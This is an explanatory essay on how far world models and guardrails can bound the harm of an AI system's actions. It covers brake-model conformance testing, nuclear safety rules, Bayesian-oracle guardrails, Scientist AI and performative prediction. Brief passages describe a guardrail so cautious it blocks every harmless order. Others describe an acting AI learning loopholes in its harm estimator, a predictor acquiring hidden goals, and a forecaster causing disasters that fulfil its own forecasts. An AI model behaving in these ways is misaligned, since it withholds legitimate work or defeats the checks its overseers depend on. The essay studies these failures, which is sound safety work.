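Observations that fall inside the bound support only the same limited claims as any other run of successes. For example, if nobody tested in winter, the observations provide no information about whether the bound holds on ice.

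A fact about how the system works is a much better reason to believe a bound. If the wind farms that feed a line can generate at most 200 megawatts together, they can't add more than that, even in a storm worse than any on record. The engineers still have to make sure that nobody connects another wind farm.

### Fitting a bound to a brake

Reachset conformance testing is a systematic way to look for violations. Engineers run the real system, give the model the same inputs, and check at every time step whether the measurement falls within the model's predicted range. They can also use a computer to find a narrow range that contains all the measurements, and use that in the model. *Reachset-Conformant System Identification* (2024) describes conformance as necessary and sufficient for transferring safety properties to the real system, but adds that engineers can check it only for the samples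 they have.

*Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Lützow, Urbano and colleagues, 2026) used a car brake on a test bench as the real system. In each of eight tests, friction between the brake pad and the disc slowed the disc from the equivalent of 100 km/h. The team varied the temperature and used dry, wet and corroded surfaces. It recorded the brake's pressure and torque 100 times over 1.5 seconds.

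The team first fitted a separate predictive model to each test. A single predictive model for six of the tests had a mean squared error in pressure 8 to 16 times that of the separate models. But even a coarse division of the operating conditions gave 96 combinations, and each would have needed its own data and model.

For the bounding model, the team replaced six uncertain numbers with ranges just wide enough for the model's bounds to contain all the measurements from the same six tests. Those bounds also contained every measurement from the two tests the team had not used.

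This was a fairly gentle trial, because both of those tests used dry brakes, while the six others included the wet and corroded ones. The statistical guarantee is weak too. If new tests are like the old ones, the expected chance that the model contains a new test is at least

1 − (number of fitted parameters)/(number of tests + 1).

With six parameters and six tests, the guarantee is 1 − 6/7, or about 14%. A 99% guarantee would take 599 tests. Lützow and colleagues acknowledge that eight tests are enough to demonstrate the method but not to provide a useful guarantee.

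The team then doubled a setting in the brake's pressure controller and ran a ninth test. Between 0.2 and 0.4 seconds into the recording, the pressure rose faster than the old model allowed, so one test refuted the bound for the modified brake. To contain the new data, the team widened the model's allowance for pressure response speed by about a third and nearly tripled its allowance for torque errors. The new model contains the ninth test because the team fitted it to do so, and that test is its only evidence about the modified brake.

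More data strengthens the guarantee, but slowly. For the pendulum, which needed five parameters, 500 runs were enough to guarantee with very high confidence that the model contains at least 95% of new runs. Raising this to 98% takes about 1,160 runs. Lützow and colleagues warn that these guarantees don't hold if the operating conditions change. Because the method keeps the ranges as narrow as the data permit, some measurements lie right at the edge, where a slightly more extreme one would fall outside.

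### What a wide bound costs

Engineers can always make a bound safer by widening it, but this makes it less useful. A model that allows any friction above zero is sound on ice, but it sets no limit on the stopping distance, so the verifier can't use it to prove that the car will stop in time. Even if the model sets a lower limit of 0.1 on friction, the car could go no faster than 27 km/h, including on dry roads in summer, if it had to be certain of stopping within 29 metres.

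For the grid, suppose that only the wind can change the load on the line, which now carries 700 megawatts. If engineers use past records to limit that change to 80 megawatts, the controller can safely send up to 220 megawatts more. If they use the wind farms' full capacity of 200 megawatts as the limit, it can send only 100 megawatts more. The second limit is far more trustworthy, but it leaves more than half of the line's spare capacity unused.

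Bounds also widen as the verifier looks further ahead. If the model only limits changes in load to 80 megawatts per hour, the load could rise by 320 megawatts in four hours. The worst case is then 1,020 megawatts even if the controller does nothing. Real swings partly cancel out, but the verifier can account for this only if the model includes a justified limit on the total change.

Combining models tends to widen their ranges further. Lützow, Urbano and colleagues proved that if each part of a system has a reachset-conformant model, the combined model is reachset-conformant for the whole system. This is very useful because different teams can test different parts. But when the researchers joined a model of the brake's hydraulics to a model of its friction, the result had wider ranges than the model of the whole brake, partly because they had set the ranges for each part separately. The combined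 model also had 21 fitted parameters, for which the formula above gives no guarantee with only eight tests.

Another drawback is that an assumption that is cautious for one quantity can be optimistic for another. Suppose one car follows another at 20 m/s and both brake at the same moment. A modeller assumes a friction of 0.3 for both cars, because low friction seems cautious. Both then need 68 metres to stop, so it appears that they can't collide, however small the gap. But if the front car has better tyres and stops in 29 metres while the rear car still needs 68, the gap must be at least 39 metres. The cautious assumption for the front car is high friction. A model can cover this case by letting the two frictions vary independently instead of using a single low value for both.

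People may also stop taking a pessimistic model seriously, as the engineers did when Crater predicted severe damage to *Columbia*. Suppose a verifier rejects 100 orders in a month, and the grid's operators later work out that 99 of them would have been harmless. They will be tempted to override the next rejection or to narrow the bound. Narrowing it may be right, but only if they have evidence that the real range is narrower, and not just because the rejections are inconvenient.

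### Prescribed pessimism in nuclear safety

US nuclear regulators have decades of experience with this trade-off. If a large pipe breaks in a water-cooled reactor, the cooling water escapes while radioactive decay keeps heating the fuel. In such a loss-of-coolant accident, an emergency system must pump in enough water to protect the fuel's metal casing, or cladding. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) requires companies to show by calculation that the cladding would get no hotter than 2,200°F (about 1,200°C).

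When the NRC's predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission, issued the rules in 1974, it prescribed many of the assumptions. eCFR's *Appendix K to Part 50*, part of the online edition of US federal regulations, still lists them. For example, a company must assume that:

- the reactor has been running at 1.02 times its licensed power, unless the company can justify a smaller allowance for errors in its instruments
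- the decay of fission products releases 1.2 times as much heat as a 1971 standard gives
- once efficient boiling has stopped at some point on a fuel rod, it doesn't return there while the water is escaping, even if the calculated conditions would allow it
- the most damaging single failure of the emergency equipment has occurred

The first two assumptions together raise the decay heat by about 22%. According to a 1999 NRC staff paper, such features were necessary at first because there was too little experimental evidence.

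Appendix K is pessimistic overall, but it isn't a sound abstraction. For some stages of the accident, a company's formula for how fast heat leaves the fuel only has to give values at or below the average of the measurements, so in many real cases the fuel could cool more slowly than the formula predicts. The rules also restricted the Dougall–Rohsenow heat-transfer formula because it is too optimistic in some conditions. The calculated temperatures are high because many of the assumptions raise them, even though not every assumption is a true bound.

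The cautious assumption again depends on the question. Higher pressure in the containment building helps the water cool the fuel, so a company must use a conservatively low pressure when it calculates cooling. Engineers checking whether the building could burst must assume a high pressure.

Over the following years, research showed that the cladding would stay much cooler in a real accident than Appendix K calculations suggested. In 1983, NRC staff said they would let companies use statistics to justify relaxing any pessimistic assumptions that the rules did not require. The final rule in the Federal Register (1988) also let companies replace the prescribed assumptions with a realistic model. Companies that do this have to estimate the model's uncertainty and show "a high level of probability" (eCFR) that the reactor would stay within the limits. Engineers call this method best estimate plus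 uncertainty.

The NRC explained that the old calculations were conservative but inaccurate, and that relying on them might lead companies to adopt worse cooling systems and operating procedures. The old rules also restricted some reactors unnecessarily, which made electricity more expensive. The commission decided against adding an extra safety margin to the uncertainty estimate, because the change was meant to produce a realistic answer.

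The NRC kept Appendix K as an option indefinitely because it thought both methods protected the public adequately. One reason was that large pipe breaks are so improbable that the choice of method has little effect on overall risk. In 2000, it noted that most evaluations still used Appendix K.

During the consultation, some people asked the NRC to make companies report only the errors that had made their results too optimistic. The NRC refused, because a major error in either direction raises doubts about the whole model. Errors in opposite directions also don't cancel out. If one correction raises the calculated temperature by 40°F and another lowers it by 40°F, the company must count the total change as 80°F, which is above the 50°F threshold for prompt reporting.

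This history supports starting with a pessimistic model and relaxing it as evidence comes in. But the NRC could relax its rules because researchers had done the experiments, and because pipe breaks are rare even if the model is wrong. The builders of a world model for actions that nobody has tried lack such experiments, as the regulators did in 1974. The builders also can't count on dangerous situations being rare if an AI system chooses the actions.

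### How would a maturity profile score a bound?

On the PCMM, the friction model would score about 0 for representation, because it reduces the tyres, the road and the weather to one number. A simulation that included every groove in the tyres could score 3. But if it assumed dry asphalt, it would be wrong in the rain, which the simple model covers. A team that raised its score by replacing the range with a precise value could make a sound bound unsound.

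The PCMM doesn't rule out simple models, since each project sets the levels it requires and could accept a 0 for representation. The validation score is a bigger problem. It would depend on how well the team had measured the difference between the model's 68 metres and the real stopping distances, but the team needs to know whether any real stop was longer than 68 metres. NASA's scale requires agreement with data, but a model that allowed any outcome would agree with all data.

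A profile for bounding models would need an element for containment, meaning the evidence that reality stays inside the bound. The levels might look like this:

| Level | Evidence for containment |
|---|---|
| 0 | Judgement alone |
| 1 | The bound contains the existing records, and the team has stated which quantities it limits, in which direction and in which conditions |
| 2 | The bound also contains the results of tests that other people chose in order to break it, and the team has calculated what share of future cases it should contain |
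| 3 | Independent reviewers also accept a physical or design reason why nothing can fall outside, and operators watch for violations during use |

Ammann's programme includes monitoring tools that would check whether incoming observations fit the model. Even a harmless violation should return the score to 0 until the team has explained it. The profile should also record every time the team widens the bound, because a bound that has held from the start is more credible than one the team has had to widen five times, even though both contain all the data so far.

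The bound's width needs a separate entry, or teams could earn a high score with a bound too wide to use. One measure is the share of ordinary actions that the verifier can approve. For the grid, engineers could take a year of orders that human operators sent without trouble and count how many the verifier would have approved.

A team might reach level 3 for the wind farms, because a wind farm's equipment limits how much it can generate. The closest equivalent for electricity demand is the combined capacity of all customers' connections to the grid. Demand could not exceed that limit, but the limit is so high that the verifier would reject almost every order.

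## Can a learned model put a sound bound on its own ignorance?

A learned model can put a sound bound on its own ignorance only if the theories it includes contain the true one, and no test can fully establish that. Engineers have no useful upper limit for electricity demand, so an AI system could instead learn many theories and reject an order if any sufficiently plausible one predicts harm.

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, worked out when this gives a guarantee. If several theories of the world fit the data equally well and one of them is correct, but we don't know which, most of them could be wrong about the harm. The highest estimate of harm among them is still at least as high as the correct one. In practice, some theories are much more plausible than others, and a learner that held back whenever any conceivable theory predicted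 harm would never act. The paper's mathematics is about which theories the learner can safely ignore.

### Three theories of a frosty evening

A theory here is a complete account of how likely any observations are, together with the probability that each action causes harm. The learner gives every theory a prior weight and updates it by Bayes' rule:

posterior weight ∝ prior weight × probability of the data under the theory.

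Suppose a grid controller wants to send an order on a frosty evening, and the order will overload a line only if demand surges. The learner has three theories:

| Theory | Weight | Chance of overload |
|---|---|---|
| Surges are rare | 90% | 0.1% |
| Surges are occasional | 8% | 1% |
| Surges are common | 2% | 50% |

The operators accept a risk of up to 2%. Under the most likely theory, the risk is 0.1%, so a guardrail that relied on that theory would approve the order. A guardrail that used the weighted average, 1.17%, would also approve it. A cautious guardrail would reject the order because of the third theory, even though that theory is probably wrong.

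Bengio and colleagues first consider independent data, where every observation comes from the same source and none affects the others. Their rule multiplies each theory's weight by the probability of harm under that theory, then picks the theory with the largest product. The products here are 0.0009, 0.0008 and 0.01, so the rule picks the third theory and rejects the order.

With enough independent data, the true theory ends up with more weight than any other. The chosen theory's product is then at least as large as the true theory's and its weight is no greater, so its probability of harm must be at least as high. But nobody knows how much data is enough. After four quiet frosty evenings, the third theory's weight falls to about 0.13% and the rule switches to the first theory. Even if surges are common, four quiet evenings in a row happen one time in 16, and the rule would then approve an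 order with a 50% chance of overloading the line.

A controller's data also isn't independent, because its own orders affect what it observes next. The second result allows for this. The learner keeps a set of plausible theories, and a theory belongs to the set if it has at least a share α of the combined weight of itself and all the likelier theories. If α is less than δ times the true theory's prior weight, then with probability at least 1 − δ, at all times and for every action,

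true chance of harm ≤ highest chance of harm under any theory in the set.

This works because the data can count against the true theory only by bad luck. The chance that its weight ever falls below δ times its starting value is at most δ. The theory that surges are common started at 2%, so if it is true, its weight has at most a 5% chance of ever falling below 0.1%. The learner can therefore get a 95% guarantee by setting α just below 0.001. Five quiet evenings would then remove the theory from the set, which happens one time in 32 if surges are common. With α at 0.01, two quiet evenings would be enough, and those happen one time in four.

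The bound covers every action at once, so it holds however many orders the controller searches through, if the premises are true.

### When caution blocks everything

Suppose the third theory is instead that a hidden fault gives every order from the AI controller a 50% chance of overloading the line. The guardrail then rejects every order. With no orders going out, operators can't gather evidence against the theory, so the controller stays blocked permanently. The theory about surges was easier to test because operators can observe surges without sending an order.

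Bengio and colleagues list overcaution as an open problem, because even a very large dataset may be consistent with some simple theory under which harmless actions are harmful. They suggest having a mentor demonstrate safe behaviour. On the grid, human operators could send some of the blocked orders themselves while watching the line, but this would help only if the supposed fault would also affect orders sent by humans.

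Their experiment measured how much reward an agent loses by being cautious in a game with ten slot-machine arms. Each arm has ten visible features that are on or off, and its average reward is the number of switched-on features that appear on a hidden list. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible lists, all with equal prior weight. The agent plays for up to 25 turns and learns about the list from its rewards. A reward above a certain threshold makes the machine explode and ends the game, so the arms with the highest average rewards are also the most likely to cause an explosion.

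The team compared four guardrails over 10,000 games at several levels of acceptable risk. Two used the rules above, one averaged over all the theories, and one used the true list. With α near 0, the plausible-set guardrail rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions but little reward. With α near 1, it rejected few actions and the machine often exploded. At values in between, it performed much like the averaging guardrail, sometimes slightly better and sometimes slightly worse. The rule for independent data was about as cautious as the plausible-set rule with a small α. Even the guardrail that used the true list had many explosions when it allowed a 10% risk per action, because 25 such actions have a 93% chance of causing at least one explosion.

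The guarantee was weak at practical settings. With a prior weight of 1/1,024 for each list, 95% confidence requires α to be below about 1/20,000, and an α above 1/1,024 gives no guarantee. In a separate test with random actions, the highest estimate in the set was at least as high as the true risk much more often than the theory guaranteed. But a guardrail with a large α owed its good overall record to the less dangerous arms, and it usually underestimated the risk for arms that had a true 50% chance of exploding.

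### What if a premise is false?

The game satisfied the premises by design. In a real application, doubt about any of them would limit the guarantee, just as doubt about a world model limits a proof that relies on it.

#### The true theory is in the set

Bengio and colleagues show what can happen when the true theory is not among those the learner considers, using an example that amounts to tossing a coin. Suppose the coin is fair, but the learner considers only two theories, that it lands heads 60% of the time or 40% of the time. After 1,000 tosses, there is about a one in four chance that heads lead by 20 or more. A lead of 20 makes the odds in favour of the first theory 1.5²⁰, or more than 3,000 to one. If tails is harmful, the learner is then almost certain that the risk is 40%, when it is really 50%. Later the lead will reverse, and the learner will become just as certain of the other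 theory. It will keep switching between the two however much data it gets.

A validation exercise could detect this failure. About 5,000 heads in 10,000 tosses is some 20 standard deviations from what either theory predicts, so an assessor would see that neither fits. But if every theory fits the records from calm weather and none includes ice on the lines, an assessor running the same check would find nothing wrong.

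*Embedded Agency* explains why it matters more for actions than for predictions if none of the theories a Bayesian learner considers is true. Even then, the learner's total prediction error can exceed that of any theory it considers by only a limited amount, which depends on that theory's prior weight. But the existing proofs that such a learner acts well assume that one of those theories is true.

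#### Its prior weight is not negligible

Learners that consider very many theories often halve the prior weight for each extra bit in a theory's description. A 100-bit theory, about 12 characters of text, then has a prior weight of around 10⁻³⁰, and a realistic theory of a national grid would be far longer. To include that realistic theory in the set, α would have to be so small that the set would also include a huge number of false alarms.

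If α is too large, the true theory can drop out of the set, and the bound then fails without warning. Validation can't measure the true theory's prior weight, because nobody knows which theory is true. But an assessor can calculate the smallest prior weight the guarantee covers, α/δ, and check whether the theories that experts take seriously have prior weights above it.

#### The learner calculates the weights accurately

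A computer can list 1,024 theories but not every theory of a grid. Bengio and colleagues expect to train a neural network to estimate the weights, and they warn that finding the plausible set is much harder than estimating the weights. If the network gave the theory that surges are common a hundredth of its correct weight, that theory would drop out of the set and the order would go ahead. Bengio and colleagues also worry that the AI system proposing the actions could learn to find loopholes in the estimator, which would bring back the problem of an optimiser that exploits its model.

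Assessors can compare the estimates with exact answers on small problems such as the slot-machine game. This should expose crude mistakes, but not the rare ones that an optimiser might find in a much larger problem.

#### Harm is correctly defined

Two theories could differ only in whether harm means that the line overloads or that a sensor records an overload. While the sensor works, the data can't favour either theory. If an order disables the sensor, the records will favour the wrong theory. A small α offers some protection, because both theories will probably stay in the set until the first failure. If the correct theory counts tampering with the sensor as harm, the guardrail can then block the first attempt.

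Validation with independent instruments could reveal a broken sensor, but not a wrong definition of harm. If people defined harm as an overloaded line and forgot about hospitals losing power, the guardrail would permit an action that cut power to a hospital without overloading a line, even if every instrument worked perfectly.

### Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposed a system called Scientist AI, which would explain and predict the world without having goals of its own. It could serve as a guardrail, blocking another AI system's action if the estimated chance of harm is too high. It could also reject questions about scenarios it rates as almost impossible, since its estimates of what would follow from them are unreliable. This is a sensible precaution, but it only helps when the system gives strange scenarios a low probability.

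Bengio launched a nonprofit in Montreal to build the system, as LawZero (2025) announced that June. Its formal safety case came a year later, when Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, described a predictor that approximates the posterior over statements in ordinary language. Its training data distinguish "someone claimed X" from "X is true", and its training never rewards it for the effects of its answers. The main theorem is

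chance that training produces a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

To define R, the paper groups randomly initialised predictors by how well they meet the training objective. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group, and C is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. The paper argues that R is small because serious harm would take many coordinated errors. In one illustration, harm requires a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot to misjudge 100 messages to each of 100 users. If each error had an independent probability of 1%, the chance of all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. The theorem doesn't assume independence, and a single shared mistake could make that outcome far more likely. The paper accepts that nobody can directly compute C or R in practice, and that tests could refute the claim that R is small but not certify it.

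Unlike the 2024 bound, this theorem concerns whether the predictor will develop hidden goals, and it measures danger by the ideal posterior, not by what would really happen. If the data contained no hint that an engineered microbe could spread, an honest predictor would underestimate the danger but could still count as safe under the theorem. The paper says that whether the posterior reflects the relevant hazards is a separate question. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) likewise says that the safety case doesn't by itself cover one-off honest mistakes.

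The new guardrail is also less cautious in one respect. It uses the predictor's overall estimate, which averages over theories, instead of the most alarming plausible theory. In the frosty-evening example, that average was low enough to approve the order. (The actual rule compares the odds of harm if the system releases an answer with the odds if it withholds it, so the result would depend on the threshold.)

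The 2026 paper still assumes that at least one of the causal models considered is correct. It defends this assumption on the grounds that the models can be written in any natural language, mathematics or computer code, so they should be able to express any known scientific theory. That is a good reason to think that a correct model can be written down. But the paper's prior shrinks exponentially as descriptions get longer, so a complicated one could still have a tiny weight.

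Nobody can yet validate a finished Scientist AI. In July, LawZero (2026) announced a donation of computing resources from NVIDIA to train and evaluate Scientist AI's core components. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reported in November that the first working products were planned for 2027.

### Theories that are only partly specified

In infra-Bayesianism, which Kosoy and Appel have developed since 2020, each hypothesis is a set of probability distributions. A hypothesis is true if the true distribution is always in the set, so the learner doesn't need a complete true theory. For example, "the chance of heads is between 40% and 60%" is true of the fair coin that the other learner failed on. These hypotheses resemble the interval models engineers write by hand, except that the learner has to find out from experience which hypothesis to trust.

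The learner still has to consider at least one true hypothesis, but this is much easier when a hypothesis can leave things out. In one class of hypotheses from *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025), which ARIA partly funded, each hypothesis covers only one recommended action in each situation and leaves the outcomes of other actions open. Similarly, a hypothesis about the grid could specify a result for small orders and leave the results of large ones open.

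The main results bound regret, how far the learner's total reward falls short of what it could have guaranteed if it had known the true hypothesis from the start. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) gives an algorithm for choosing among slot-machine arms whose outcomes are known only to follow some distribution in a set, and proves an upper bound on the algorithm's regret and lower bounds for some special cases. The 2025 paper extends the theory to more general decisions, including ones where actions change the situation. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) reports an advantage over ordinary reinforcement learning in the worst case.

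A limit on regret doesn't make each action safe, because the learner can make harmful mistakes while it finds out which hypothesis is true. Suppose the limit after n orders equaled the harm from √n blackouts. After 10,000 orders, the average loss would be at most 1% of a blackout per order, but that still allows 100 blackouts. A good long-run average is no use for a microbe that might spread. The 2024 bound applies to each action, but it needs a complete true theory. Open-ended AI would need a bound that applies to each action and works with partial theories.

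### What an assessor could inspect

A single fitted model gives the assessor one estimate for each order. With an explicit set of theories, the assessor can also see how much the plausible ones disagree. In the frosty-evening example, their estimates ranged from 0.1% to 50%, although the average was 1.17%. The assessor can then see which theory caused the rejection and what to test next. Here, the operators should record demand on more frosty evenings.

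Better still, the assessor can supply a missing theory. If each theory gives a probability for the data, the relative weight of any two follows directly from Bayes' rule:

weight of A / weight of B = (prior of A / prior of B) × (probability of the data under A / probability of the data under B).

Nobody has to list all the other theories to calculate this. An engineer who worries about ice on the lines could write down a theory that includes it, compare its weight with the leading theory's, and see whether it would have changed any approvals. If outsiders keep finding plausible theories that would have blocked approved orders, the set is too narrow. If many independent experts look for such theories and find none, that is some evidence that the set is wide enough, though not proof.

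The assessor can also test the whole procedure in invented worlds. For each test, the assessor would choose a theory, generate data from it and check whether the bound held, counting results for the most dangerous actions separately. Some of these worlds should follow theories that the learner doesn't consider, to show how badly the bound fails and whether any warning appears first.

Much of this would be harder with Scientist AI, because a neural network would estimate the probabilities without storing a complete list of theories. Scientist AI is meant to put its reasoning into explicit statements that people can audit, but an assessor would see only a sample of them. Bengio and colleagues also acknowledge that the network might hold beliefs it can't put into words.

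Most of this evidence would count towards uncertainty quantification on the PCMM, where the top score of 3 allows no significant assumptions. The assumption that the true theory is in the set is highly significant, so a strict assessor would have to withhold a 3 even if every calculation were correct.

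## What happens when acting on the model changes the system it describes?

If people or machines react to a model's use, they change the system it describes, so even perfect agreement with data gathered beforehand is weak evidence of safety. Researchers use the term "performative prediction" for predictions that change the outcome because people or systems act on them.

### A forecast that moves its own target

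Suppose an electricity company forecasts how far above normal the load on its grid will be each evening. The load turns out to be

y = 10 + bθ

megawatts above normal, where θ is the published forecast and b measures how customers react to it. While the company publishes nothing, θ is in effect 0, and its records show a rise of 10.

Let b be 0.5, perhaps because customers who expect high demand charge their cars in case of a power cut. The company's records support a forecast of 10, but when it publishes 10, the load rises by 15. It refits its model and publishes 15, and the load rises by 17.5. The forecasts eventually settle at 20, which comes true because 10 + 0.5 × 20 = 20.

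Now let b be −1.5, because customers' batteries and heaters automatically avoid evenings with a high forecast and crowd into evenings with a low one. Refitting then makes the errors grow:

| Round | Forecast (b = 0.5) | Outcome (b = 0.5) | Forecast (b = −1.5) | Outcome (b = −1.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 15 | 10 | −5 |
| 2 | 15 | 17.5 | −5 | 17.5 |
| 3 | 17.5 | 18.75 | 17.5 | −16.25 |

A forecast of 4 would have come true, since 10 − 1.5 × 4 = 4, but each refit moves the company's forecast further from 4. In both cases the company started with correct records and fitted them perfectly.

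### When refitting settles down

In 2020, Perdomo, Zrnic, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt built a general theory of such loops, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) survey in *Performative Prediction*. In the theory, a distribution map D takes a model's parameters, θ, and gives the distribution of data that will appear once people use that model. Ordinary machine learning assumes that D(θ) is the same for every θ.

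Let Risk(θ, D) be the average error of model θ on data from D. A model is performatively stable if no other model would do better on the data that result from using it:

Risk(θ, D(θ)) ≤ Risk(θ′, D(θ)) for every θ′.

It is performatively optimal if no other model would do better on the data that would result from using that other model:

Risk(θ, D(θ)) ≤ Risk(θ′, D(θ′)) for every θ′.

Developers can test for stability with the data they have, by refitting the model and checking whether another model performs better. To test for optimality, they would need to know how people would react to models that nobody has used. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) gives this difference as one reason to prefer stability as a goal.

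Repeated refitting converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ/β.

Here ε limits how far the data shift when the model changes by a given amount. The number γ is how sharply the measure of error curves upwards around the best fit, and β is how much its slope can change when the data change. Each round of refitting multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. For the electricity forecasts, with squared error, γ equals β and ε is the absolute value of b, so refitting converges if b is between −1 and 1. With b at 0.5, the distance from 20 halves every round.

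### A forecast can come true and still be bad

The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that economic forecasting was impossible using economic theory and statistics alone, because any authoritative forecast would change what people did. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954) replied in *The Predictability of Social Events* that a public prediction can still come true. Herbert Simon, also in 1954, reached the same conclusion about election forecasts, which can draw voters to the likely winner or to the underdog.

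Their argument can be drawn on a square chart, with forecasts from 0 to 1 along the bottom and the resulting outcomes, also from 0 to 1, up the side. If the outcome changes without jumps as the forecast changes, its curve must meet the diagonal, where forecast and outcome are equal. But Jordan (1980) found in *On the predictability of economic events* that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist, even in otherwise well-behaved economies, unless it is based on a very narrow class of data.

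The argument also fails if a small change in the prediction makes the outcome jump, as often happens when people act on a threshold. For example, schools may give extra help to every pupil whose predicted chance of graduating is below a cutoff. A verifier also applies a threshold, since it approves an order with a predicted peak of 1,000 megawatts and rejects one with 1,001.

Farina and Perdomo (2026) discuss a simple case of this kind in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*. To adapt it to a power grid, suppose companies fill a line whenever the published forecast puts the chance that it will be full at 50% or less, and avoid it otherwise. If the forecast is 0%, companies fill the line, so the refitted forecast is 100%. Companies then avoid the line, and the next forecast is 0% again. No forecast is stable. Even when a stable model exists, finding it can be computationally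 intractable.

Farina and Perdomo avoid this problem by choosing at random among a series of models. Many standard learning methods produce a series that is stable as a mixture, meaning that no single model would have a noticeably lower average error on the data that results from using the mixture. The proof needs no assumption about how people respond. On the power line, the forecasts from such a method would hover around 50%, but the line would still be full about half the time, and the forecasts wouldn't help predict when.

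The stable forecast of 20 megawatts in the first example has a different drawback. It is perfectly accurate, and even performatively optimal, but the load would have risen by only 10 megawatts if the company had kept its forecast private.

*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) shows that if forecasts affect only the outcomes, a forecaster who can randomise can always make predictions that match those outcomes on average. But these predictions may be the worst available. In Perdomo's example, an event's probability is one percentage point above the forecast for forecasts up to 50%, and one point below for higher ones. A forecaster who alternates at random between 50% and very slightly more will pass practically any test of calibration, which is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. The event then happens about half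 the time, so the average squared error is about 0.25. A forecast of 0% or 100% would reduce it to 0.01.

If the event is a blackout, a forecast of 0% makes it very unlikely and a forecast of 100% makes it almost certain, yet both have the same error. An AI forecaster trained only for accuracy could therefore learn to cause predictable disasters. *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points* examines this problem for AI systems whose answers influence the world. In *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, Treutlein and Hudson propose a change to training that leads to forecasts that come true. This would make the forecasts honest, but an honest forecast can still have bad effects, as the coin toss and the extra 10 megawatts illustrate.

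### The Lucas critique

Economists have faced a similar problem with models that governments use to choose policies. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation: A Critique* (1976), Robert Lucas argued that patterns in economic data depend partly on the policy in force when the data were collected. People plan around what they expect the government to do, so a new policy can change the patterns that a model relies on to predict that policy's effects.

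Suppose an electricity company cuts its price on a few random evenings and finds that customers use 10% more power. The experiment correctly measures the effect of occasional discounts, but it doesn't show that cutting the price every evening would raise use by 10%. On the cheap evenings, customers were doing laundry they had saved up. If every evening is cheap, they have no reason to wait, and total use may hardly change.

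This is awkward for the formal definition of guaranteed-safe AI, in which the world model takes a state and an action as inputs but not the policy that chose the action. The discount is the same action in both cases. The designers could include past discounts in the state, since customers learn from them what to expect. But customers may also read about a new policy before it has produced any actions.

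Using a model can also make it more accurate. *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) cites a study in which the sociologists MacKenzie and Millo found that the Black–Scholes–Merton formula for pricing financial options "made itself true" by shaping how traders behaved. Later comparisons of the formula with market prices were therefore partly measuring how many traders used it.

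### Accurate models that harm patients

A medical example shows why a model's accuracy after deployment should not be treated as evidence of safety. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven et al., 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer because of the side effects. The hospital builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast a tumour grows, then treats only the patients with the best predicted survival, who are those with slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withdraws the treatment from the patients who benefit from it.

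With invented figures, and equal numbers of patients in each group, the results might be:

| Tumour | Six-month survival when everyone is treated | Six-month survival when the model decides |
|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing | 60% | 60% |
| Fast-growing | 40% | 20% |
| All patients | 50% | 40% |

Medical researchers often judge a model by how well it separates patients who survive from those who don't. The usual measure, AUC, is the chance that the model ranks a random survivor above a random non-survivor, with ties counting as half. Here AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.71, so the model appears to have improved even though 100 more of every 1,000 patients die within six months.

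Effective treatment can also make a good model look inaccurate. If a model correctly identifies people at high risk of a heart attack and doctors treat them effectively, many of the predicted heart attacks never happen. The AUC may fall, and a hospital that monitors only accuracy might withdraw a model that was saving lives.

Calibration is no better as a general test. It would have changed in the radiotherapy example, because the model predicted 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours and only 20% of them survived. But van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model can stay calibrated both before and after deployment only if it changes no treatments, or changes them only where treatment doesn't affect the outcome. Useful and harmful models will therefore both lose their calibration.

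The proofs cover a simple setting, with one yes-or-no feature and a past policy of treating either everyone or no one. They also cover only models that predict from a patient's characteristics without taking the treatment as an input. A world model predicts the result of each possible action, so it could in principle stay calibrated and still be useful. But to do so here, it would have to predict accurately how patients with fast-growing tumours fare without radiotherapy, and the hospital's records contain no such patients.

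Withholding something on the basis of a model's predictions can also hide the model's mistakes. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a hypothetical hospital that offers ECMO, in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, only to patients with at least a 10% predicted chance of survival. Some stem-cell transplant patients fall below the cutoff. Their survival may get worse because they no longer receive ECMO, and if the technology later improves enough to save them, the hospital's data will not show it. Even when such a patient would have died with ECMO, the death looks like confirmation of the prediction. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* treats this as a problem in its own right, because it prevents doctors from learning whether the prediction was correct.

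*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less weight to outcomes that earlier predictions have influenced. Van Amsterdam and colleagues say the best test is a trial that randomly gives some doctors access to the model and compares their patients' average outcomes with those of other doctors' patients. This directly measures whether using the model helps. They note that guidance from US and European medicines regulators on monitoring AI still focuses mainly on predictive performance.

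### When a world model is the gatekeeper

People can react to what a verifier permits even if its world model is never published, as in Dalrymple and colleagues' example of drivers who become more aggressive around self-driving cars. Dalrymple and colleagues add in a footnote that powerful AI will probably create unprecedented situations itself, so developers should assume that conditions will change.

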